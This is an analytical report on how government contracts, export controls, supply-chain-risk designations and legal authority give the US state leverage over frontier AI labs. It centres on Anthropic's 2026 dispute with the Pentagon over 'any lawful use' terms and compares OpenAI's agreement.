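# How much leverage government dependence gives the state over the decisions of frontier AI labs

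## What leverage means and what the labs depend on the government for

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. None is state-owned, but the US government buys their models, grants their staff security clearances, controls what they may export and holds emergency powers over production. People also move between jobs at the labs and in government. How far these ties let the state change what a lab does became an open dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

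Anthropic's quarrel with the government should have been minor, judged by the revenue at stake. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, says Anthropic was one of four US companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reported that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in those six months, it would have made up about 1.2 per cent of that revenue.

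Yet President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days. Anthropic kept the two exceptions the government had disputed. But the government, a very small customer, had still affected the company's dealings with other businesses and the distribution of its products, and the size of its contracts does not explain how.

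### Power as the other side's dependence

Leverage, in what follows, is the ability to change a lab's decision by controlling something the lab would lose by refusing. The idea comes from sociology. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful, as if power were a trait. The same person can dominate one partner and give way to another, so power belongs to the relation between two parties. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

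P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives. A usually needs something from B too, and Emerson defined A's power advantage as B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. Even when the two are equal, each side may have a strong hold on the other. The state can therefore badly want a lab's models and still be able to hurt the lab.

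Emerson also treated power as a potential. It becomes visible only when A makes a demand B would rather refuse, so years of smooth contracting are poor evidence about leverage in either direction.

His second factor, the availability of alternatives, partly explains the puzzle. A lab that loses a government contract can sell the same model to a bank or find money from thousands of other sources, but only the government can issue an export licence or a security clearance.

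Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the argument to firms and called it resource dependence. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The external control of organizations*, an organisation depends more on an outsider when the resource is more important, when the outsider has more discretion in allocating it, and when control over it is more concentrated. In one of their two studies involving governments, Israeli managers said they would give up more return to invest in a development area the government had created if their firms made a larger share of their sales to the government. In the other, American defense contractors that depended more on the government replied more favourably to women who applied for jobs, at a time when affirmative-action law called for this.

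Both results are correlations, and the Israeli one relies on what managers said they would do. They also make the Anthropic case look more surprising, since a firm with so small a share of its sales going to the government should have felt little pressure. In their review of the field, *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) found some of the book's other evidence weak because its analyses of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for a single firm. The book's general account of dependence is the part that applies best to AI labs, and sales to the government are only one measure of that dependence.

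Dependent parties can also try to reduce the imbalance, and Emerson listed four ways to do so. The weaker side can want the resource less, find other sources, get the stronger side to value what it offers more highly, or close off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. Davis and Cobb described how firms do this in practice. Firms can find other suppliers, form alliances or, at some risk, give the party they depend on a seat on the board. A company that depends on government contracts might recruit former senators or cabinet members, "trading sovereignty for support".

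### When a lab gives in

A simple model puts these pieces together. Suppose officials ask a lab to change a decision and let it know what refusal will bring. Let c be the cost to the lab of complying, L its loss if the officials carry out the threat, and p the probability it assigns to their doing so. The lab yields when

c < p × L

The loss L consists mainly of the government revenue itself and spillover loss, which is revenue the lab loses from private customers, partners or investors because of the government's action.

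Suppose, as a hypothetical, that complying with a government demand would cost a lab $500 million. If refusing put only a $200 million contract at risk, the lab would refuse even if it were certain the government would carry out its threat. If refusing also risked $5 billion in spillover losses, L, the total at risk, would be $5.2 billion, and the lab should yield once it thinks the threat is more than 9.6 per cent likely to be carried out. Without the contract, that threshold would be 10 per cent, so nearly all of the leverage comes from the spillover.

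Anthropic's own disclosures fit this pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that the company told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or ask for extra contractual protection. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the warning does not measure the loss. Harris and Cho recorded caution among contractors but also a surge in public use of Claude. L is a net figure because a public fight with the government can also win customers.

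Investors may matter more than customers. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint, enough to make up for many lost contracts. But it also had roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. With obligations that large, it has to care what lenders and shareholders think of its standing in Washington.

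The cost of complying, c, is harder to estimate. It includes broken promises and the people who leave over them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, expected senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to leave first because they have strong convictions and enough wealth to quit. The cost can also shrink over time as the weaker party adjusts its values until the demand no longer hurts, which Emerson called cost reduction. This gets the weaker party past one demand but leaves it just as exposed to the next.

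That leaves p, which depends on the state's own calculation. Officials have reason to carry out a threat when its cost to them is smaller than the direct gain plus the value of the example:

k < g + e

Here k is what the state loses by punishing the lab, g is what it gains from punishing this particular lab, and e is what it gains because other labs are watching. The lab's p is its estimate of how likely this inequality is to hold.

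As k rises, p falls. If the government excludes a lab whose models it wants, it loses those models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former officials made this point in an October 2026 court brief. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Jhallard took the argument further in a thought experiment about how coercion could destroy what officials wanted from a lab. The government compels the lab to hand over a model on the government's terms, and within months that model is out of date. The government then compels changes to the next model, key researchers leave, investors lower their valuation of the company, and the state ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

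The state can lower k by finding other suppliers. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would not rely on a single provider again, Fortune (2026) reported. Here the government is using Emerson's remedy of cultivating alternatives, and each workflow it moves makes the next threat easier to carry out.

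The example term, e, raises p. A punishment that hurts the government too might not be worthwhile with only one lab and one demand, but it can be with several labs and years of negotiation ahead, if it makes the other labs easier to deal with. A court finding gives some support to this reading of the Anthropic case. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. Anthropic has since argued that the later ruling against it leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

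Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain build weapons, a tool they may not use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. This explanation corresponds to a large g in the inequality and does not depend on making an example of anyone. The two explanations are compatible, and both point to a higher p, but they have different implications for the next lab. If g drove the decision, a lab with no such restrictions has little to fear, whereas if e did, any public refusal is dangerous.

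### Dependence and legal authority

Leverage from dependence comes from the government's ability to withhold money, access or favours, so a lab that gives those up is free of it. The government also has legal authority, which binds even a company with no government contract. By the time of the June export controls, the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products more than three months earlier, which left little federal business to threaten, but the Commerce Department could still restrict the company's models.

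Legal authority and purchasing power strengthen each other. A statute can raise p and L in a negotiation without anyone invoking it. During the February talks, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. Jhallard thought it unclear how the act could have applied, but the threat still set off a wide discussion. Purchasing power can also acquire legal reach. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as prime contracts. The government's decision about its own purchases therefore also binds other companies.

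Authority is weaker than dependence in one respect, because a company can challenge the use of authority in court, while it is much harder to sue over a contract that never arrives. But the government can improve its odds in court by relying on more than one legal ground. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, lost on one and won on the other, and "only had to win once", in the words of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If each of two independent grounds has an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. Real cases on the same facts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a second statute still raises the chance that the government's action survives.

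### Which decisions, and which part of the state

A lab may comply with the government on one decision and refuse on another, because c and p vary from decision to decision. Four kinds of decision matter here.

Terms of use set what customers may do with a model. Officials can check compliance by reading the contract, and changing a clause takes little engineering work, though it may seriously compromise the lab's principles. Model release decisions determine when a model comes out and who can have it. Delay hurts a lab in a market where the leader changes within weeks, but officials can easily order a delay and see whether the lab complies.

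Safety practice means the testing a lab does, the safeguards it adds and the behaviour it trains into its models. It overlaps with terms of use, because a model can refuse a task that the contract allows. According to Steptoe, the appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's designation relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Research priorities, meaning what a lab chooses to build next, are the hardest for outsiders to influence. Jhallard noted that the government cannot cleanly specify what a training run should produce. Without a clear specification, officials will struggle to tell whether a lab has delivered what they wanted. Money may influence research priorities more effectively than threats.

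"The state" also refers to several bodies with separate powers. The White House directs agencies, the Pentagon buys from companies or excludes them, the Commerce Department licenses exports, Congress writes the statutes, and courts decide whether the others have followed them. These bodies often disagree. Judge Lin found the Pentagon's conduct retaliatory, and a month later two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit appeals panel found "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concerns. The executive branch has also been inconsistent. In May, while the designation was in force, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

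A lab can look for allies in one government body against another, which is how Anthropic won in San Francisco. But a settlement with the Pentagon would not bind the Commerce Department, so a lab cannot be sure that complying with one demand removes the threat behind the next.

### Main events of 2025 and 2026

Harris and Cho and Steptoe give most of the dates up to September 2026.

- July 2025: the Pentagon signs contracts of up to $200 million each with four US AI companies, including Anthropic.
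- 27 February 2026: President Trump directs federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk designation.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth issues the formal determination under two statutes.
- 1 May 2026: the Pentagon has agreements with eight technology companies, Anthropic not among them, for AI on its classified systems.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department reportedly imposes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.
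- 30 June 2026: the government lifts those controls.
- August 2026: Judge Lin rules one of the two designations unlawful.
- 25 September 2026: the D.C. Circuit upholds the other by two votes to one.
- 20 October 2026: seventeen former officials urge the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus, with the Pentagon dispute among the risks.
- 18 November 2026: the administration asks the full court to refuse a rehearing, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported.
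- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq.
- 20 November 2026: Michael says on CNBC that the company remains a supply-chain risk, while Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case.

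## How much of the labs' revenue comes from government

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. This report calls the part of a lab's revenue that comes from such contracts its direct revenue share. Reuters saw the prospectus in early October, before its public filing, and Mint carried the Reuters report under the title *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

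The dollar value of this share depends on the year it covers. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, so if the 1 per cent refers to that year, all government agencies together paid the company less than $46 million. For the twelve months to June 2026, when revenue was about $19.7 billion, the limit would be about $197 million. Any share for 2026 would be low partly because of the February ban on federal use of Claude.

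The direct share probably leaves out some government spending on Claude. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reported that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. An agency that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may pay Amazon, which then pays Anthropic. Contractors also build Claude into services they sell to the Pentagon. If Anthropic counts only its own contracts with agencies, the share of its revenue that ultimately comes from government is higher than the prospectus figure, though nothing suggests it is large.

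### Contract ceilings and actual spending

News coverage has usually cited a larger figure. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, wrote that the government had cancelled "a $200 million contract". That sum was a ceiling on what the agency could order, and an agency pays only for what it orders, which can be far less. If the 1 per cent refers to 2025, all agencies combined paid Anthropic less than a quarter of that ceiling during the year, although the contract was in force for only the second half.

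Deals with civilian agencies can be an even worse guide to revenue. Labs have offered these agencies their models at nominal prices, so a deal can cover much of the federal government while earning the lab almost nothing. The lab may hope that officials will pay full price later, once they are used to its model.

Anthropic expected its government business to grow. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports what three executives told a federal court in March, when the company sued over the blacklisting. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. He expected it to pass $500 million in 2026 and reach multiple billions within five years.

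These forecasts make the contract loss more serious than the government's past share of revenue implies, but they don't make the government a major customer. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and half a billion dollars would have been 1.5 per cent of that. Public-sector sales were growing quickly, but so was the rest of the company's revenue.

### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

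The result is similar for OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. A $200 million contract spent in full within a year would be 1.5 per cent of that. For Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, the percentage would be much smaller. Neither estimate covers all government revenue, because both companies have other public customers, and Google also sells cloud computing and office software to agencies.

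SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors in a filing for a share offering that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, and that a deterioration could materially harm its ability to keep existing work and win more, Mint reported. The government buys rocket launches and satellite services from SpaceX, which have little to do with xAI's models. But if xAI refused a demand about its models, officials could respond by withholding launch contracts. The revenue at stake would then be SpaceX's, so xAI's own accounts would be a poor guide to its exposure.

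Officials would have to consider that carefully, since the government needs the rockets. Still, two labs with equally small AI contracts can face very different threats if one belongs to a company that sells the government something else.

### How a government action reaches private revenue

Anthropic has no parent company that sells rockets, so the threat to it came mostly through other businesses. A lab in effect takes on some of its customers' dependence on the government, and defense contractors are the most direct case. A company that depends on Pentagon contracts will drop a software supplier rather than risk them, even if its lawyers think the supplier is probably still allowed. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the company could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Microsoft, which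 has built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, filed its own brief about the urgent compliance costs that contractors faced, S&P Global reported.

Cloud resellers could do Anthropic the most damage because they sell so much of its technology. If they had sold just over 2 per cent less of it in 2025, Anthropic would have lost about as much revenue as the most its government contracts could have brought in. Amazon and Google also want government business, so they have some reason to distance themselves from a supplier in trouble with the Pentagon.

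Amazon and Google have stronger reasons to keep working with Anthropic, because both invest in it and sell it computing power. In April, after the ban, Anthropic finalised an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also signed a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for more computing capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. The ban apparently didn't disrupt Anthropic's business with either Amazon or Google, which would have been the largest possible spillover.

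Other companies may leave out of caution. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that one partner had switched from Claude to a rival model for a project at the US Food and Drug Administration, ending more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total. A $15 million contract was on hold, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract because of "the situation" with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had written to ask what association with Anthropic might mean for them.

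Banks don't need the Pentagon's permission to use Claude, but they can choose among several good models. When those models are about equally good, a small doubt about one supplier may be enough to lose it the sale. The June export controls gave customers a more practical worry, because Anthropic complied by switching off the two models for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. Customers who learn from this will spread their spending across several labs, and Anthropic will lose some of that money even though the controls were brief. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries.

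The last way the government can affect a lab is through its investors, and how much they matter depends on timing. Rao warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and would raise the cost of the funds Anthropic needs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that by the autumn Anthropic had spending commitments of $895.4 billion, with about $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September.

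A company is especially exposed to government pressure in the weeks before it sells shares. Officials can then do more financial harm by unsettling investors than by cancelling a contract, and they don't have to give up any technology to do it. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its November offering, so a 1 per cent lower share price would have cost it $794 million, nearly four times the Pentagon contract's ceiling.

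### What the spillover adds

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed a run rate, or full-year revenue projected from a shorter period, of $14 billion, according to The State of AI, a website on the AI industry. Compared with that figure, the executives' claims imply three quite different estimates of how much the company stood to lose.

| What the loss includes | Amount | Share of the $14 billion run rate |
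|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract, with the whole ceiling spent in one year | $200 million | 1.4% |
| The contract plus the private deals Smith described | about $500 million | 3.6% |
| Rao's estimate for the whole business, "multiple billions", taken as $2 billion | $2 billion | 14.3% |

The middle row assumes that Smith's examples don't overlap and that all the money would have arrived within a year. Both assumptions probably inflate the loss. Rao's estimate already includes government work, so if the government business at risk were worth $200 million, about 90 per cent of the loss in the last row would be spillover.

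If complying would again cost a lab $500 million, the threat of losing both the contract and Smith's deals would give it no financial reason to yield. If it stood to lose $2 billion, it would have a financial reason to yield once it thought the threat was more than 25 per cent likely to be carried out.

Rao's estimate was very uncertain. He said he had adjusted it for how likely each customer was to "take a maximal reading" of the government's actions. Customers did not know how far the designation reached, and one that read it as broadly as possible might drop Claude altogether. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the estimate ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to multiple billions, S&P Global reported. At the bottom of that range, the spillover could be worth little more than the contract itself.

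Anthropic was also asking a judge to block the government and needed to show serious harm, so it had an incentive to stress the worst case. Smith's accounts of a partner switching and a customer cutting its contract deserve more weight than Rao's projection, because they describe things that had already happened. But the amounts involved total hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would have to be in the billions to support the claim that the government has strong leverage.

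### Revenue after the ban

Anthropic's revenue did not collapse after the ban, although the upper estimates had seemed to threaten that. Los Angeles Times' *From $4 billion to $9 billion* (2026) reported that the company's run rate rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion at the end of the year. In April 2026, less than two months after the ban, Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had also grown, from 500 in February to more than 1,000. That same month, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

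The quarterly accounts show the same thing. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and the half-year total. Revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter, the first full one after the ban, compared with 132 per cent in the quarter before.

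None of this shows what Anthropic would have earned without the ban. If Rao was right and the company lost $2 billion, its revenue for the first nine months would otherwise have been $35.24 billion instead of $33.24 billion, a difference of about 6 per cent. Anthropic earned roughly thirteen times as much in those months as in the same months of 2025. With growth that fast, the losses among defense contractors could have been as bad as Rao feared without being noticeable in the totals.

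The ban may also have brought in customers, since Harris and Cho recorded a surge in public use of Claude. Rao's most serious warning was that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the government's actions were allowed to stand. A judge ruled one of the two designations unlawful in August, so the actions stood only in part.

Growth then fell to 47 per cent in the third quarter. Delayed effects of the ban could have contributed, since large companies often take months to change suppliers. thezvi instead blamed the quality of the models, saying that users disliked several Claude releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The blogger also mentioned concerns about one Anthropic model's data retention, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Cost may also have contributed, since Axios had described businesses pushing back against their AI bills in June. These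 other explanations all fit the timing better than the February ban, which was followed by the fastest quarter of growth that year.

The share offering is a better test of Rao's warning about investors, because it came after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the other designation and with the Pentagon dispute listed among the risks. Investors pressed for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, down from the $2 trillion under discussion. The reasons Asianet Newsable relayed were volatile markets, too much exposure to AI, political opposition to data centres and doubts about when big technology companies would profit from AI, and they did not include the Pentagon.

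Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but the government's actions didn't prevent the company from raising capital.

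The sale also weakens this channel for the future, because a company with that much new money can wait longer before asking investors for more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the offering had strengthened the company's finances and that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

Another lab could not count on the same outcome. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, just after the ban, and was gaining customers faster than any plausible spillover from the ban could drive them away. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. A lab with losses that large has to keep raising money from investors, so a government action that made them hesitate for just a few months could hurt it far more than the same action hurt Anthropic.

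## Contract terms, termination and the "any lawful use" demand

Even a contract worth 1 per cent of a lab's revenue has to state what the buyer may do with the model, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over that clause. Officials could press for the wording they wanted as any buyer could, by ordering less, letting the contract lapse, putting new conditions in the next one or going to a competitor.

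### What the Pentagon bought

The July 2025 awards went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year prototype contracts. Under a prototype contract, a company develops and tests a system before the government decides whether to buy it on a large scale.

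Under its June 2025 contract with OpenAI, the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of a possible $200 million, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The government contracts database HigherGov lists the deal as an "other transaction agreement", a form that avoids many of the standard procurement rules. The Pentagon later extended it by a year, to June 2027, and HigherGov's figure for its potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Under this agreement, the Pentagon could spend or withhold the remaining 99 per cent of the $200 million as it liked, though OpenAI may have earned more through other agreements.

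Officials can use that discretion without making any formal decision. If the government doesn't exercise an option to order more, it owes the supplier no explanation. A lab hoping for the other $198 million has a reason to keep the government happy, even if nobody threatens it.

The government can also end work it has already ordered, even if the supplier is not at fault, under a right called termination for convenience. It normally pays for the work done so far, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. The Constitution limits this right. Judge Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that free-speech protection extends to government contractors, and that when an agency ends a contract over a supplier's speech, courts weigh that speech against the government's interests as a buyer.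 A supplier that relies on this protection has to prove that its speech was the motive, which is difficult if officials don't disclose their reasons.

Winning such a case does not restore the lab's government business. In her March ruling, reproduced online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Her injunction blocked the government's wider measures but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers.

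### The negotiation

The Pentagon first made its "any lawful use" demand when Anthropic had a chance to expand its government business. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for them was looser than its policy for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

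For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. The demand therefore produced substantial concessions before the dispute became public, although Anthropic's wish to sell more to the military may explain some of them.

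Other developers were uneasy too. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers in the last quarter of 2025 over intellectual property and permitted uses.

Hegseth made the demand policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). In the same AI strategy, he wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) explained that under this language, AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, instead of a higher standard written specifically for AI.

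Hegseth's order left Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, little room to grant Anthropic an exception. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. On 15 January Amodei detailed his proposed limits. He said they were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

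Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports on the talks quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act.

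The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said the language made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the federal ban.

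The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Late on 5 March he announced that there was no active negotiation, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported. If Michael meant what he wrote in the email, the remaining disagreement over wording was small.

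The threat to end the contract had failed by the February meeting because Amodei had already offered to leave. Hegseth's additional threats, which went beyond the contract, also failed.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, subject to checks by the courts, whereas a company's executives answer to its shareholders. If every supplier could add its own limits, what soldiers were allowed to do would depend on whose software they had, and could change whenever a supplier rewrote its policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

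Officials also worried about how the exclusions would work in practice. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

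In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave quite different reasons for the two exclusions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models are too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

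Amodei argued that AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for everyone.

The democratic argument is much stronger against the surveillance exclusion than against the weapons exclusion. A manufacturer that calls its product unsafe for some purpose usually knows more about the product's safety than the buyer does. But Anthropic's objection to surveillance that Congress had left legal was a political judgement, and an elected government has good reason to resent such judgements from a supplier.

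A company does not make an activity illegal by declining to help with it. Whether its refusal amounts to a veto depends on how many other suppliers the government has. According to Bloomberg, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute, so restricting Claude came close to restricting the military. By 1 May, eight companies had classified agreements, so one lab's refusal would have constrained the Pentagon much less.

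The idea that elected government sets the limits through law also has a weakness, because some of the rules on military AI are the Pentagon's own policies. The main one for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered Hegseth in June to update within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to whatever future policies allow, including policies its customer writes. Congress could remove this objection by setting the limits in statute.

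The two exclusions were also weaker in practice than either side's language suggested. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's promise.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Trump's ban. The company said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics asked why the Pentagon would accept limits from OpenAI that it had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

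OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had rejected, followed by limits that mostly depend on existing rules. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stricter language on surveillance.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Does it go beyond existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
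| Testing of autonomous systems | Rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version | No, although it names a fixed version |
| Private information, February text | Handling complies with the Fourth Amendment and named surveillance laws | No |
| Domestic law enforcement | No use except as the law permits | No |
| Domestic surveillance, March text | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Probably yes |
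| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No service without a new agreement | Yes |

The weapons clause is the weakest of OpenAI's limits because it prohibits nothing where the Pentagon's policy requires no human control. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied regardless of that policy.

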